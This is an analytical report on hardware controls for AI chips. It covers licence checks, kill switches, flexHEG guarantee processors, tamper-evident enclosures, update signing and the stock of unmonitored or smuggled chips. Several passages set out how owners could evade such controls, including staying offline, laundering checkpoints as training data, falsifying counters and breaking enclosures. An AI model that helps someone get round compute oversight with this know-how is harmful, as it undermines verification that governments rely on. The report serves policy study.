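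Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access. In 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while preventing the government from listening in. The Center mistakenly describes this as a major design flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The episode is therefore better evidence that users can get around a built-in control than that intruders can exploit one. Clipper was also designed to let the government read private conversations, whereas a licence check only has to verify a signature and keep count.

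Supporters reply by pointing to this narrow purpose, and protecting legitimate users is one of the goals of Petrie's embedded design. A small circuit with one task is easier to inspect than firmware that manages the whole chip, so this argument supports the embedded design more than the one chipmakers could deploy soonest.

Even the embedded design sends random numbers out of the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip for each renewal, and concedes that this may worry companies that keep their data centres disconnected from the internet. If 10,000 chips renewed every day, about 100 megabytes would leave daily, and the company could not tell random numbers from encrypted copies of its own data. It would have to trust the circuits that generate the numbers, or have experts examine those circuits.

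*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favours chips that deactivate themselves in unauthorised places, but only as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and supplement export controls. This is a sensible aim for dealing with smugglers, but it doesn't answer the Center's concern about honest users, who risk a shutdown even if smugglers get around the check.

### Who signs the licences

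Whoever issues the licences can stop every chip that needs one by refusing to renew it. A country that imports its chips would be giving a foreign government that power over its companies, universities and public services. Ansari calls this objection political rather than technical, and doubts that better engineering can resolve it. Comparing licensing to nuclear inspection doesn't answer the objection, because the IAEA works with its members' consent and cannot switch off their power stations.

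CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US rules. Nvidia denied that one existed. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the regulator has also asked whether Nvidia's location software could give the United States access to secure systems.

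These suspicions weaken one of the commercial arguments for licensing. Petrie suggests that chipmakers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. But those customers would have to accept a chip that the United States could openly stop, and some of them already fear that it can stop chips secretly. They might still buy the chip if the alternatives were much slower, but they would have a strong reason to develop their own.

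Supporters propose sharing the authority to sign. Petrie mentions requiring several regulators, or for example two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence. Ansari describes a proposal under which all or a majority of a set of governments would have to approve. Sharing protects against a stolen key, but it also changes who can shut the chips down, as an example with three governments shows:

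| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal to issue licences | Governments that must refuse to stop all the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

If all three governments must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. This could suit rival powers that have agreed to pause AI development together, since either side could enforce the pause. A country worried about being cut off would prefer the first row, in which one friendly government is enough to keep its chips running. But that government could also license chips for a forbidden project. Requiring two of the three signatures is a reasonable compromise only if the country does not expect two of the governments to act together against it.

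Petrie advises against letting chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because refusing a customer would bring them bad publicity. They could still deliver the licences through their existing servers. If an independent regulator decided instead, Ansari warns that large AI companies might influence it to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments might use it to suppress research.

### Foster's licensing bill

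Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can show where chips are but cannot disable them. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs attributes this choice to concern about backdoors. The Chip Security Act does not require a way to disable chips either, but Representative Bill Foster, one of its cosponsors, wants to go further.

*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, May 2025) described Foster's original plan, under which regulators would write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster thought it was time to discuss both, although blocking startup would be technically harder. Infobae reports that Foster will propose a licensing requirement in a separate bill in 2027.

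Export Compliance Daily reported that some critics of location tracking had warned it could lead to more intrusive controls on chips. Foster's plan shows that the warning was reasonable, at least about what one of the Act's supporters wants. Congress may not agree with Foster, since the June text of the Act barred the Commerce Department from requiring a kill switch.

The wording of the new bill will matter, because if the licence check applied only when a chip went online, a smuggler could avoid it by staying offline. Infobae says each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* says a chip would need an active licence to operate.

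Other members of Congress would make AI developers responsible for shutting down their models. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. Fines would reach $20 million a day. The bill would not require a lock in every chip, but it would work only on developers within reach of American courts.

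### If the licence server fails

Reber points out that Nvidia's GPUs are inside CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers and air-traffic radar. A rule for data-centre AI chips would probably not apply to most of these machines, because they usually contain smaller GPUs. But a hospital may send its scans to a data centre for analysis, and a laboratory may rent hundreds of large chips to study proteins. The Center warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if such systems have no backup.

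If a licence server failed, each chip would keep running until its licence expired. Suppose licences last 30 days, expiry dates are spread evenly over the month, and each licence is renewed only when it expires. After a three-day failure, 10% of the chips would have stopped. If every operator renewed ten days early, none would have stopped. Large training jobs are more sensitive to failures because their chips work in step, so one stopped chip can hold up thousands of others.

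In RAND's version, the hospital's chips would slow to 1% of their normal speed instead of stopping. A ten-second analysis would take about 17 minutes. That might be acceptable for a routine scan if no other patients were waiting, but not for a suspected stroke.

A storm that cuts both power and internet access would be more serious. When the power returned, chips with the firmware design could load a stored licence and continue. In the embedded design, all the blocks would have reset to zero, and the data centre would have to send out their random numbers and receive new licences before any chip could work. Petrie suggests sending the data by satellite in an emergency, or even carrying it on a storage device. A hospital that cannot wait for this needs a second data centre in another region, or some computers that run without a licence.

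The chip cannot distinguish a licence delayed by a server failure from one the regulator has refused to renew. Any grace period that keeps a hospital's chips running would therefore keep a smuggler's running for just as long. The regulator could reduce this conflict by giving small users longer licences. Twenty H100s running all year at 40% of full speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of the EU threshold, so a hospital with 20 chips could safely have a year-long licence. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips under such licences would have to invent 500 hospitals. That would take a lot of work, but the possibility gives the regulator a reason to verify that small users are real.

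If the signing keys were lost, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out, because the embedded design builds the matching public keys into the circuits, where nobody could replace them. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the signing keys in several places. The office that issues licences also has to stay open. In the autumn of 2025, a US government shutdown closed many federal offices for 43 days, longer than a 30-day licence would last. Automatic renewals might continue through a shutdown like that, but if the system refused a hospital's renewal by mistake, there might be nobody at work to correct it.

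## Protecting the monitor from physical tampering and controlling its updates

A monitor that assesses what a chip is computing has to change as AI changes, whereas a licence check, which only verifies signatures and keeps count, can keep the same design for the life of the chip. For example, a monitoring rule written for models trained in one long run may miss most of the computation once developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The monitor's design therefore has to guard against both tampering by an owner who might open the machine and misuse by whoever can rewrite the rules, which could harm the owner.

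The most detailed plan for such a monitor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out an expanded version. It is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. The second, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering. In the third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie argue that the technology's most distinctive advantages are in agreements between states.

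A flexHEG has two parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small computer that reads the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip and checks them against agreed rules. It can then sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train", without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. It can also block the chip if the parties want automatic enforcement. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If its sensors detect an intrusion, it erases the secret keys so that the intruder cannot sign false statements, and it may also disable the chip permanently.

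The design needs both the guarantee processor and the enclosure. The guarantee processor limits what the chip can run, and the enclosure keeps an owner from rewiring the server so that data bypasses the guarantee processor.

### Where to put the guarantee processor

The quickest option is to use a processor that is already on the chip. Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors, one of which has full access to the rest of the GPU, including its memory controllers. A firmware update could have that processor check rules, but only Nvidia can sign the update, and outside auditors cannot inspect its firmware.

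A separate module would be easier to inspect. Many servers have a replaceable management module that already measures power use and might also be able to read the GPU's memory. However, the readings would pass through components that the owner could tamper with. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing also prevented other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly, so Nvidia would have to change it.

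Petrie and Aarne think the most promising component for outsiders to modify is the network interface controller, the card that connects a server's GPUs to other servers. Modern cards carry up to 800 gigabits a second and contain encryption circuits and programmable processors. Amazon already uses its own cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which shows that a data centre can replace the standard ones.

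The network card would miss a job that fits in one rack unless it could also read the GPUs' memory, because GPUs in the same rack exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections, which do not pass through the card. That gap may be acceptable for a rule about large training runs. Seventy-two H100s at 40% of full speed would perform about 7.5 × 10^22 operations in a month, less than 1% of the EU's threshold, and newer chips would perform a few times more. The gap would not be acceptable for a rule against adapting an existing model for a harmful purpose.

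An interlock is a guarantee processor placed on a path that data must take. A network card can be an interlock for traffic between servers, while an interlock built into the chip's package could cover everything that enters or leaves the chip. The verifier would then not have to trust the chip's reports of its own work. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes an open-source interlock beneath the chip's memory stacks, where it would observe memory traffic directly.

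The closer the interlock is to the arithmetic circuits, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 over NVLink and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's total, respectively. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's latest racks already encrypt every connection between chips. In a flexHEG, however, the guarantee processor would also have to control the encryption keys so that it could identify which chips were working together.

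| Location | What it can observe | Cost and delay | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on the AI chip | Potentially the whole chip | No new hardware, but the chipmaker has to write and sign the update | A flaw in the firmware or in secure boot |
| Plug-in management module | Power use, and memory if the chip allows it | Fairly easy to add or replace | False readings |
| Network controller | Traffic between servers, and memory if the chip allows it | New or reprogrammed cards, and changes to the data centre's network | Keeping the work inside one rack, or falsifying the memory readings |
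| Interlock in the chip's package | All data and instructions that enter or leave | Roughly one to four years to add to leading designs, with the chipmaker's help | A laboratory attack, or a flaw added during manufacture |

### The sealed case

Enclosures of this kind already protect the small security modules that banks use to store keys. A fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and a circuit measures its electrical properties. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, the measurement changes and the module erases its keys. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes another method, in which a transmitter and receiver inside the case detect objects entering it by measuring changes in how radio waves travel between them. Petrie and Aarne note that the detection tests used only metal probes.

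Active sensors can respond within milliseconds, but they need a battery to keep working when the owner cuts the power. The monitor can instead derive its secret key from the mesh, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop a quick attack, so the two methods work best together.

AI chips are harder to enclose than security modules because they produce far more heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure, and an attacker could get in through any opening. One solution for liquid cooling is a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes heat to a second loop outside.

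Enclosing a whole rack would be simpler than enclosing each chip, but technicians would have to open the enclosure to replace broken parts. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If only a tenth of the interruptions had required someone to open a machine, a sealed rack of 72 chips would need opening about every eight or nine months. The designer could include spare chips to avoid opening the rack. A large enclosure also lets an attacker get many chips from one successful break-in, which lowers c, the cost of circumvention per chip.

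Erasing the keys is enough if the verifier only needs to trust the evidence it receives, because a chip without keys can't produce evidence the verifier would accept. But the owner can still use the chip. To prevent that, the enclosure has to disable the hardware, for instance by discharging capacitors through it or by permanently changing thousands of tiny switches built into the circuits. Capacitors could be added to existing designs, but the switches would require a new chip.

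*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Florentine F, 2025) tested the cruder method of destroying GPUs with small explosive charges. The paper describes the method as reliable, but three of the eight set-ups failed or gave unclear results, and the tests did not include a tamper sensor. Data centres would also need permits and trained staff to handle explosives.

False alarms are expensive if they permanently disable chips. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, the owner of 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each would lose 100 chips a year, or $3 million. That is only 0.1% of the chips' value, but a cooling failure could trigger the temperature sensors in a whole hall at once.

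In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US security standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. They consider the cost of defeating each device hard to estimate, but it determines whether a state could remove the controls from 10,000 chips or only a few.

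### Counting operations without counting them twice

Enforcing a limit on the total computation behind a model requires adding up work from thousands of chips. If each chip passes on a single running total, the system counts some work more than once. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

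In their solution, each interlock keeps a list with a separate count for every chip that has contributed, and attaches the list to all data its chip sends. When an interlock receives data, it compares the attached list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip. A chip's count can only rise, so the higher count is always more recent. The table continues the example with a third chip, C, that uses results from both A and B.

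| Step | List after the step | Total from the list | Single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 |
| C receives results from A and B and performs 400 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000, C: 400 | 3,900 | 8,900 |

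The list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training. Because the list travels with the data, a developer could not hide a large training run by presenting it as 58 small ones, as in the BLOOM example. The second run would start from the first run's model, which would come with its list.

The developer might try to get rid of the list by saving the half-trained model elsewhere and bringing it back as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect incoming data and sign its hash, or the system could accept only data whose hash somebody had recorded long before. If the limit were 10^26 operations per run and the required delay were three months, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and add more than two years of waiting. A chatbot has to accept users' questions immediately,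 so the system would have to let in small amounts of unexplained data and record how much.

The method also depends on each chip counting its own operations correctly. If the interlock reads that count from a performance counter that the operator has falsified, the total will be wrong even if the chips combine their lists carefully. The total may also leave out real work. If a chip spends a week producing failed attempts at a problem and never sends them to another chip, its operations do not appear in any other chip's list.

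An honest developer's count can be too high. The count starts when a chip powers up, so if the chip moves to a new job without restarting, the new job's count includes the old job's operations. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each chip switch off and on again before a job, which also clears any data left in its memory.

### Comparing a declared computation with what ran

Some rules, such as a ban on a certain training method, depend on more than a total. For these, Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer declare every operation and data transfer. The declarations form a compute graph, a record of how each block of data came from earlier ones. The developer can submit the whole graph in advance or declare each step as the chip performs it. Declaring in advance lets the guarantee processor reject a forbidden job before it starts, but it does not suit models that select which of their parts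 to use as they run, as many large language models now do.

The guarantee processor checks the declarations by repeating a small random part of the work. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers takes 10^12 multiplications and produces 100 million results. Recomputing one result takes 10,000 multiplications, so the processor can check 500 results with 0.0005% of the original computation. If the operator had falsified 1% of the results, those 500 checks would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one false result. A chip that had run a different job would probably fail the first check.

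These checks show that the declared work took place, but not that the chip did nothing else. An operator could declare a job that takes 60% of the chip's time and use the rest for a secret one. The guarantee processor can look for unexplained time or power use, subject to the limits of telemetry. An interlock on the only data path gives stronger protection because it can block undeclared instructions. If a processor reads results through the chip's memory connection, the operator may also be able to feed it false data.

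Large clusters also produce too much detail to store on every chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, so 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte a second. Each guarantee processor would have to summarise its part of the graph without losing the information the rule depends on. That is easy if the rule depends on a count of operations, but much harder if it depends on whether reinforcement learning is taking place.

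### Who can change the rules

The guarantee processor handles a company's most valuable secrets, so a malicious update could be worse than a malicious licence. Whoever controls updates could exempt a favoured company from a rule or add code that copies another company's model.

Petrie and Aarne propose that each device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* approved parties have signed it. The device counts each signer only once, so one party cannot supply all the signatures.

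Requiring more signatures makes an update easier to block, which is also the drawback of sharing the authority to sign licences. If five governments all had to sign, any one of them could block the fix for a flaw it wanted to exploit.

One response is to set different approval thresholds for different kinds of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a smaller majority for changing a number within an agreed range, such as a limit on training, and a larger one for replacing the whole system. This helps with routine changes, but security repairs often replace the code that enforces the rules, so they cannot safely have a low threshold. Updates can also change who may sign future ones. If three of five governments could approve such a change, they could remove the other two, so it should have the highest threshold.

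Owners may also fear a version made only for their chips. A signature proves that a government approved a version, but proving that the government signed no others would require evidence from every device that holds its private key. A public log of all approved versions would help if the guarantee processors refused any version not in it.

The owner also has to install the update. If the system only produces evidence, installation can be voluntary, because each signed statement identifies the firmware version in use. But an owner who wants to escape an enforced rule will keep the old version. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose combining updates with operating licences that specify the oldest firmware the chip may run.

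Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval between compulsory updates. An owner could then exploit a known flaw for up to three months, about three times as long as 10,000 H100s would need to reach the EU's threshold. A shorter interval would leave less time to exploit flaws but place a greater burden on data centres that stay disconnected from the internet. These data centres could receive licences through a data diode, a device that lets information in but not out. The diode would also reassure owners that their secrets could not leak through the update channel.

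### Protecting the owner from the monitor

In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad presented the idea as a way to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability without making covert surveillance possible. The monitor must not leak the owner's models and data (confidentiality), corrupt the owner's computations (integrity), or stop the chips except under the agreed rules (availability). Petrie and Aarne's design goals similarly exclude back doors for surveillance or control, and require that outsiders be able to verify the system.

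In the flexHEG design, the circuit that destroys keys or disables the chip is not connected to the guarantee processor, so even a malicious update cannot trigger it remotely. An update could still make the guarantee processor block the chip. To limit this, the designers could include a basic set of permissions that no later update can remove, such as the right to run the chip at reduced speed. But then nobody could fix a flaw in those permissions without the owner's cooperation.

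Publishing the design lets owners look for back doors themselves. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source roots of trust. OpenTitan is a design for a security chip, and Caliptra is a block that chipmakers can build into larger data-centre chips. Either could supply functions such as secure boot and key protection. Engineers would still have to connect it to the AI chip's data and add the software that checks rules.

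Davidad also argues that software can be free of exploitable bugs, citing HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. HACMS used formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. A small guarantee processor is a better candidate for formal verification than a whole GPU. But a proof would not rule out a mistake in the specification or a factory making a circuit that differs from the design.

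An open design does not show what is inside a finished chip. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways to check that a factory has made a chip as designed. They found that none gives enough protection by itself and recommend combining several. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers and acting only when two agree. One compromised processor then couldn't approve a forbidden job by itself, but it might still leak what it reads.

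Another approach avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway through which all of a data centre's traffic must pass. It would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without computation, would give the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner could then confirm that no secrets were leaving with the hashes.

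Later, the verifier could pick a hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would run the declared work again and compare the results. The owner would have to keep all the data until then. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would be at most 1,260 petabytes a year and need about €22.5 million of hard drives. This is less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size.

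The gateway protects the owner's secrets better than a processor with access to the chip's memory, but gives the verifier less control. It is meant to make the results of a secret job hard to remove from the building, but does not directly stop the job from running. It also depends on guards or sensors to ensure that no other cable or transmitter leads outside.

### How close the hardware is

Petrie and Aarne divided the development of a flexHEG into four projects and estimated the work for each.

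| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure based on existing methods | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to study existing chips, and 10–40 to design an open-source one |
| Recording and checking declared computations | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of rules | 4 person-years for simple rules, and at least 10 more for complex ones |

The total is roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts and testing them against attackers. Petrie and Aarne put the budget at $10 million to $100 million. They expected deployment to take two to four years if the parts could be added to existing servers, and longer if chipmakers had to build them in. These sums are small for the AI industry, so getting chipmakers and data-centre owners to cooperate is probably harder than finding the money. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion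 Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a publicly backed research programme with open results.

An early flexHEG prototype took detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete enclosure or guarantee processor for AI chips in 2026, although a company may have built one without announcing it. TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, is one candidate. In a recruitment post, jonathan h writes that TamperSec's product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but this is the company's description, not a test result. The gateway is also still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

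Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That date now looks unrealistic for a full system. Seals, cameras and modified firmware could be ready sooner, but they would give much weaker protection against a state that owns the building.

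## Accounting for chips that carry no control

Even a flawless, tamper-proof monitor controls only its own chip, so it achieves little if an operator can do a forbidden job on unmonitored chips. An unmonitored chip is one that can run AI but has no working control or is outside the verifier's reach. Whether such chips defeat a rule depends on how many the forbidden job needs and how many the operator can get.

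### Training takes thousands of chips, use takes a few

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations. At 40% of full speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A run at that limit would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about five times as much computation, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

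A project of that size is hard to hide. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data centre typically needs about twice the rated power of its chips, so 32,000 chips would need about 45 megawatts. Ansari mentions that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, has 500 GB of weights. Eight H100s in one server have 640 GB of memory in total, which leaves 140 GB for the text the model is working on. Training the model would take about 4,000 times as many chips as running one copy.

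One server can handle only a limited number of requests at a time, so a company with millions of users needs a large data centre, but someone who wants help with a single attack can manage without one. A stock of 1,000 unmonitored chips matters little to a ban on large training runs, because the chips would take almost eight years to complete one. The same stock could run 125 copies of a model that somebody else had trained.

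### Where the unmonitored chips are

The table lists the main alternatives to a controlled chip. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power that Epoch calculates by comparing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's.

| Source of chips | Estimated size | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already sold worldwide | 15–22 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025 | Fairly good, from company disclosures |
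| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 | Uncertain by a factor of about two either way |
| Chinese designs | Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power | A forecast |
| Consumer GPUs | No count of those doing AI work | None |
| Foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents | Very poor |

The first row covers almost every AI chip in existence, since none carries a control designed to withstand tampering by the chip's owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's later work on smuggling implies about 22 million. But most of these chips are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A US regulator could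 send inspectors to those five companies without changing any hardware.

Smuggled chips are harder to account for because their owners conceal them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated their number in two ways. The first began with indictments and press investigations alleging that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, had gone missing or been diverted. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling to reach a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the figure of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

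The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of it, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The two methods roughly agree, but they are not fully independent, because both rely on press investigations and probably count some of the same chips. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

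Other estimates are both higher and lower than Epoch's. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China had more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing it by each chip's power rating. If SemiAnalysis was counting the power of whole buildings, those numbers should be about half as large.

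Nvidia says that recent court cases involve less than 0.5% of controlled products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That figure leaves out smuggling that never reached a court. Publicly alleged smuggling alone amounts to more than 1% of the computing power Epoch estimates the world had at the end of 2025. Paper records are an even worse guide to the total. The American non-profit C4ADS searched Chinese purchasing records and shipments through third countries, and the finds from those two searches listed in Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* add up to about $22 million. By comparison, the servers in one US indictment, against employees of the manufacturer Supermicro, were worth $2.5 billion.

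If all the smuggled chips worked together, 660,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, and the low estimate would be enough for nine. In practice, the chips are divided among many buyers. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, which is enough to run many copies of a model but about a hundredth of what the forbidden training run needs. The largest alleged schemes, however, each involved tens of thousands of chips.

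US controls on Nvidia do not cover Chinese-designed chips, which are still a small part of the supply. Epoch expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. But a data centre of that size can still be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, so a treaty with China would have to cover Huawei's chips as well.

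China can also buy some foreign chips legally. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows licensed sales of chips in the H200's class, as long as China and Macau receive no more than half the volume that goes to US customers. These sales have added little so far. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

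Consumer GPUs are the least studied part of the inventory. Tom's Hardware reports that the crackdown on smuggling has led some people to adapt gaming cards for AI work, but gives no numbers. A top gaming card has 32 GB of memory, so 16 of them could barely hold the 500 GB model. They exchange data over slower connections than the chips in a data-centre server, so they would run the model much more slowly and are poor substitutes in a large training run.

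Rented capacity may exceed all smuggled chips combined, but only the cloud companies have the records. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* put the upper limit at 9 million H100-equivalents, based on what was left after American laboratories had taken their share. That limit is probably far too high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put everything available to Chinese companies, including rented Western capacity, at about 2.7 million, and a second estimate based on demand came to 2.8 million.

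### Weights that have already left

A control on training does not restrict a model that already exists, whether its weights are open or stolen. A 500 GB file of weights fits on a portable drive and takes a little over an hour to send at one gigabit a second.

Open-weight models are close to the best that companies sell. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used general benchmark scores, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer. The comparison also leaves out models that laboratories keep for their own use.

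Suppose a regulator requires every licensed chip to run a guardrail that blocks instructions for making a pathogen. If a closed model becomes able to give such instructions in January and open-weight models follow at Raschka's pace, anyone with an unmonitored server can get the same help by April. The requirement would still keep ordinary customers of the closed model from misusing it, and would give hospitals and laboratories three months to prepare.

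Deleting a dangerous model is not a reliable remedy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains that training creates many copies, because thousands of chips hold the weights and developers save unfinished versions throughout the run. A government could destroy every copy it had and still be unable to prove this to a rival. Barnett concludes that states should prevent the training of such models, because containing them afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters.

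The argument is convincing for a model that fits in one server. It is weaker for a model whose danger depends on running many copies, such as one that speeds up AI research by working as 100,000 simulated researchers. That many copies might need a data centre that inspectors could find. Barnett also warns that such research could make later models cheaper to train. An operator might then use a permitted amount of inference to escape a limit on training.

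### Waiting for old chips to become a small share

Designers of controls often expect growth to solve the problem of old chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every nine months. If this continued and every new chip carried a perfect control from today, capacity would double four times in three years, and today's chips would then make up one sixteenth of the total.

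The old chips could still do everything they can do now, and they could do more with the same number of operations because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The last column of the table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

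| Years after every new chip is controlled | World capacity (today = 1) | Uncontrolled share | H100s needed to match today's 10^26-FLOP model in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 32,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 5,400 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 16% | 900 |
| 3 | 16 | 6% | 150 |

After three years, 19 ordinary servers could train the model. They would draw about 200 kilowatts, too little to stand out on a thermal image. The uncontrolled share would have fallen 16-fold, but the old chips could train about 200 times as many such models at once.

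The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At threefold, the job would still need about 1,200 chips after three years, while at sixtyfold a single H100 could finish it in two weeks. It is also uncertain whether past gains will continue, or whether they apply equally to small projects with less skilled staff.

The relevant column depends on the danger. If a government fears that a rival will have better AI, the rival's share of computing power matters, and efficiency gains help both sides. If it fears a fixed capability, such as the ability to design a pathogen, controlled chips elsewhere give no protection against an uncontrolled one unless people use them to build defences.

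Efficiency has already weakened the 10^26 threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A treaty with that limit would have permitted these models, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also said that outsiders' estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high. A regulator who relied on such estimates could have believed that the threshold covered models that fell below it.

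Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A laboratory uses many chips for experiments before the final training run, so a limit on its total computing power could slow it even if a limit on single runs did not. But such a limit would also restrict harmless work.

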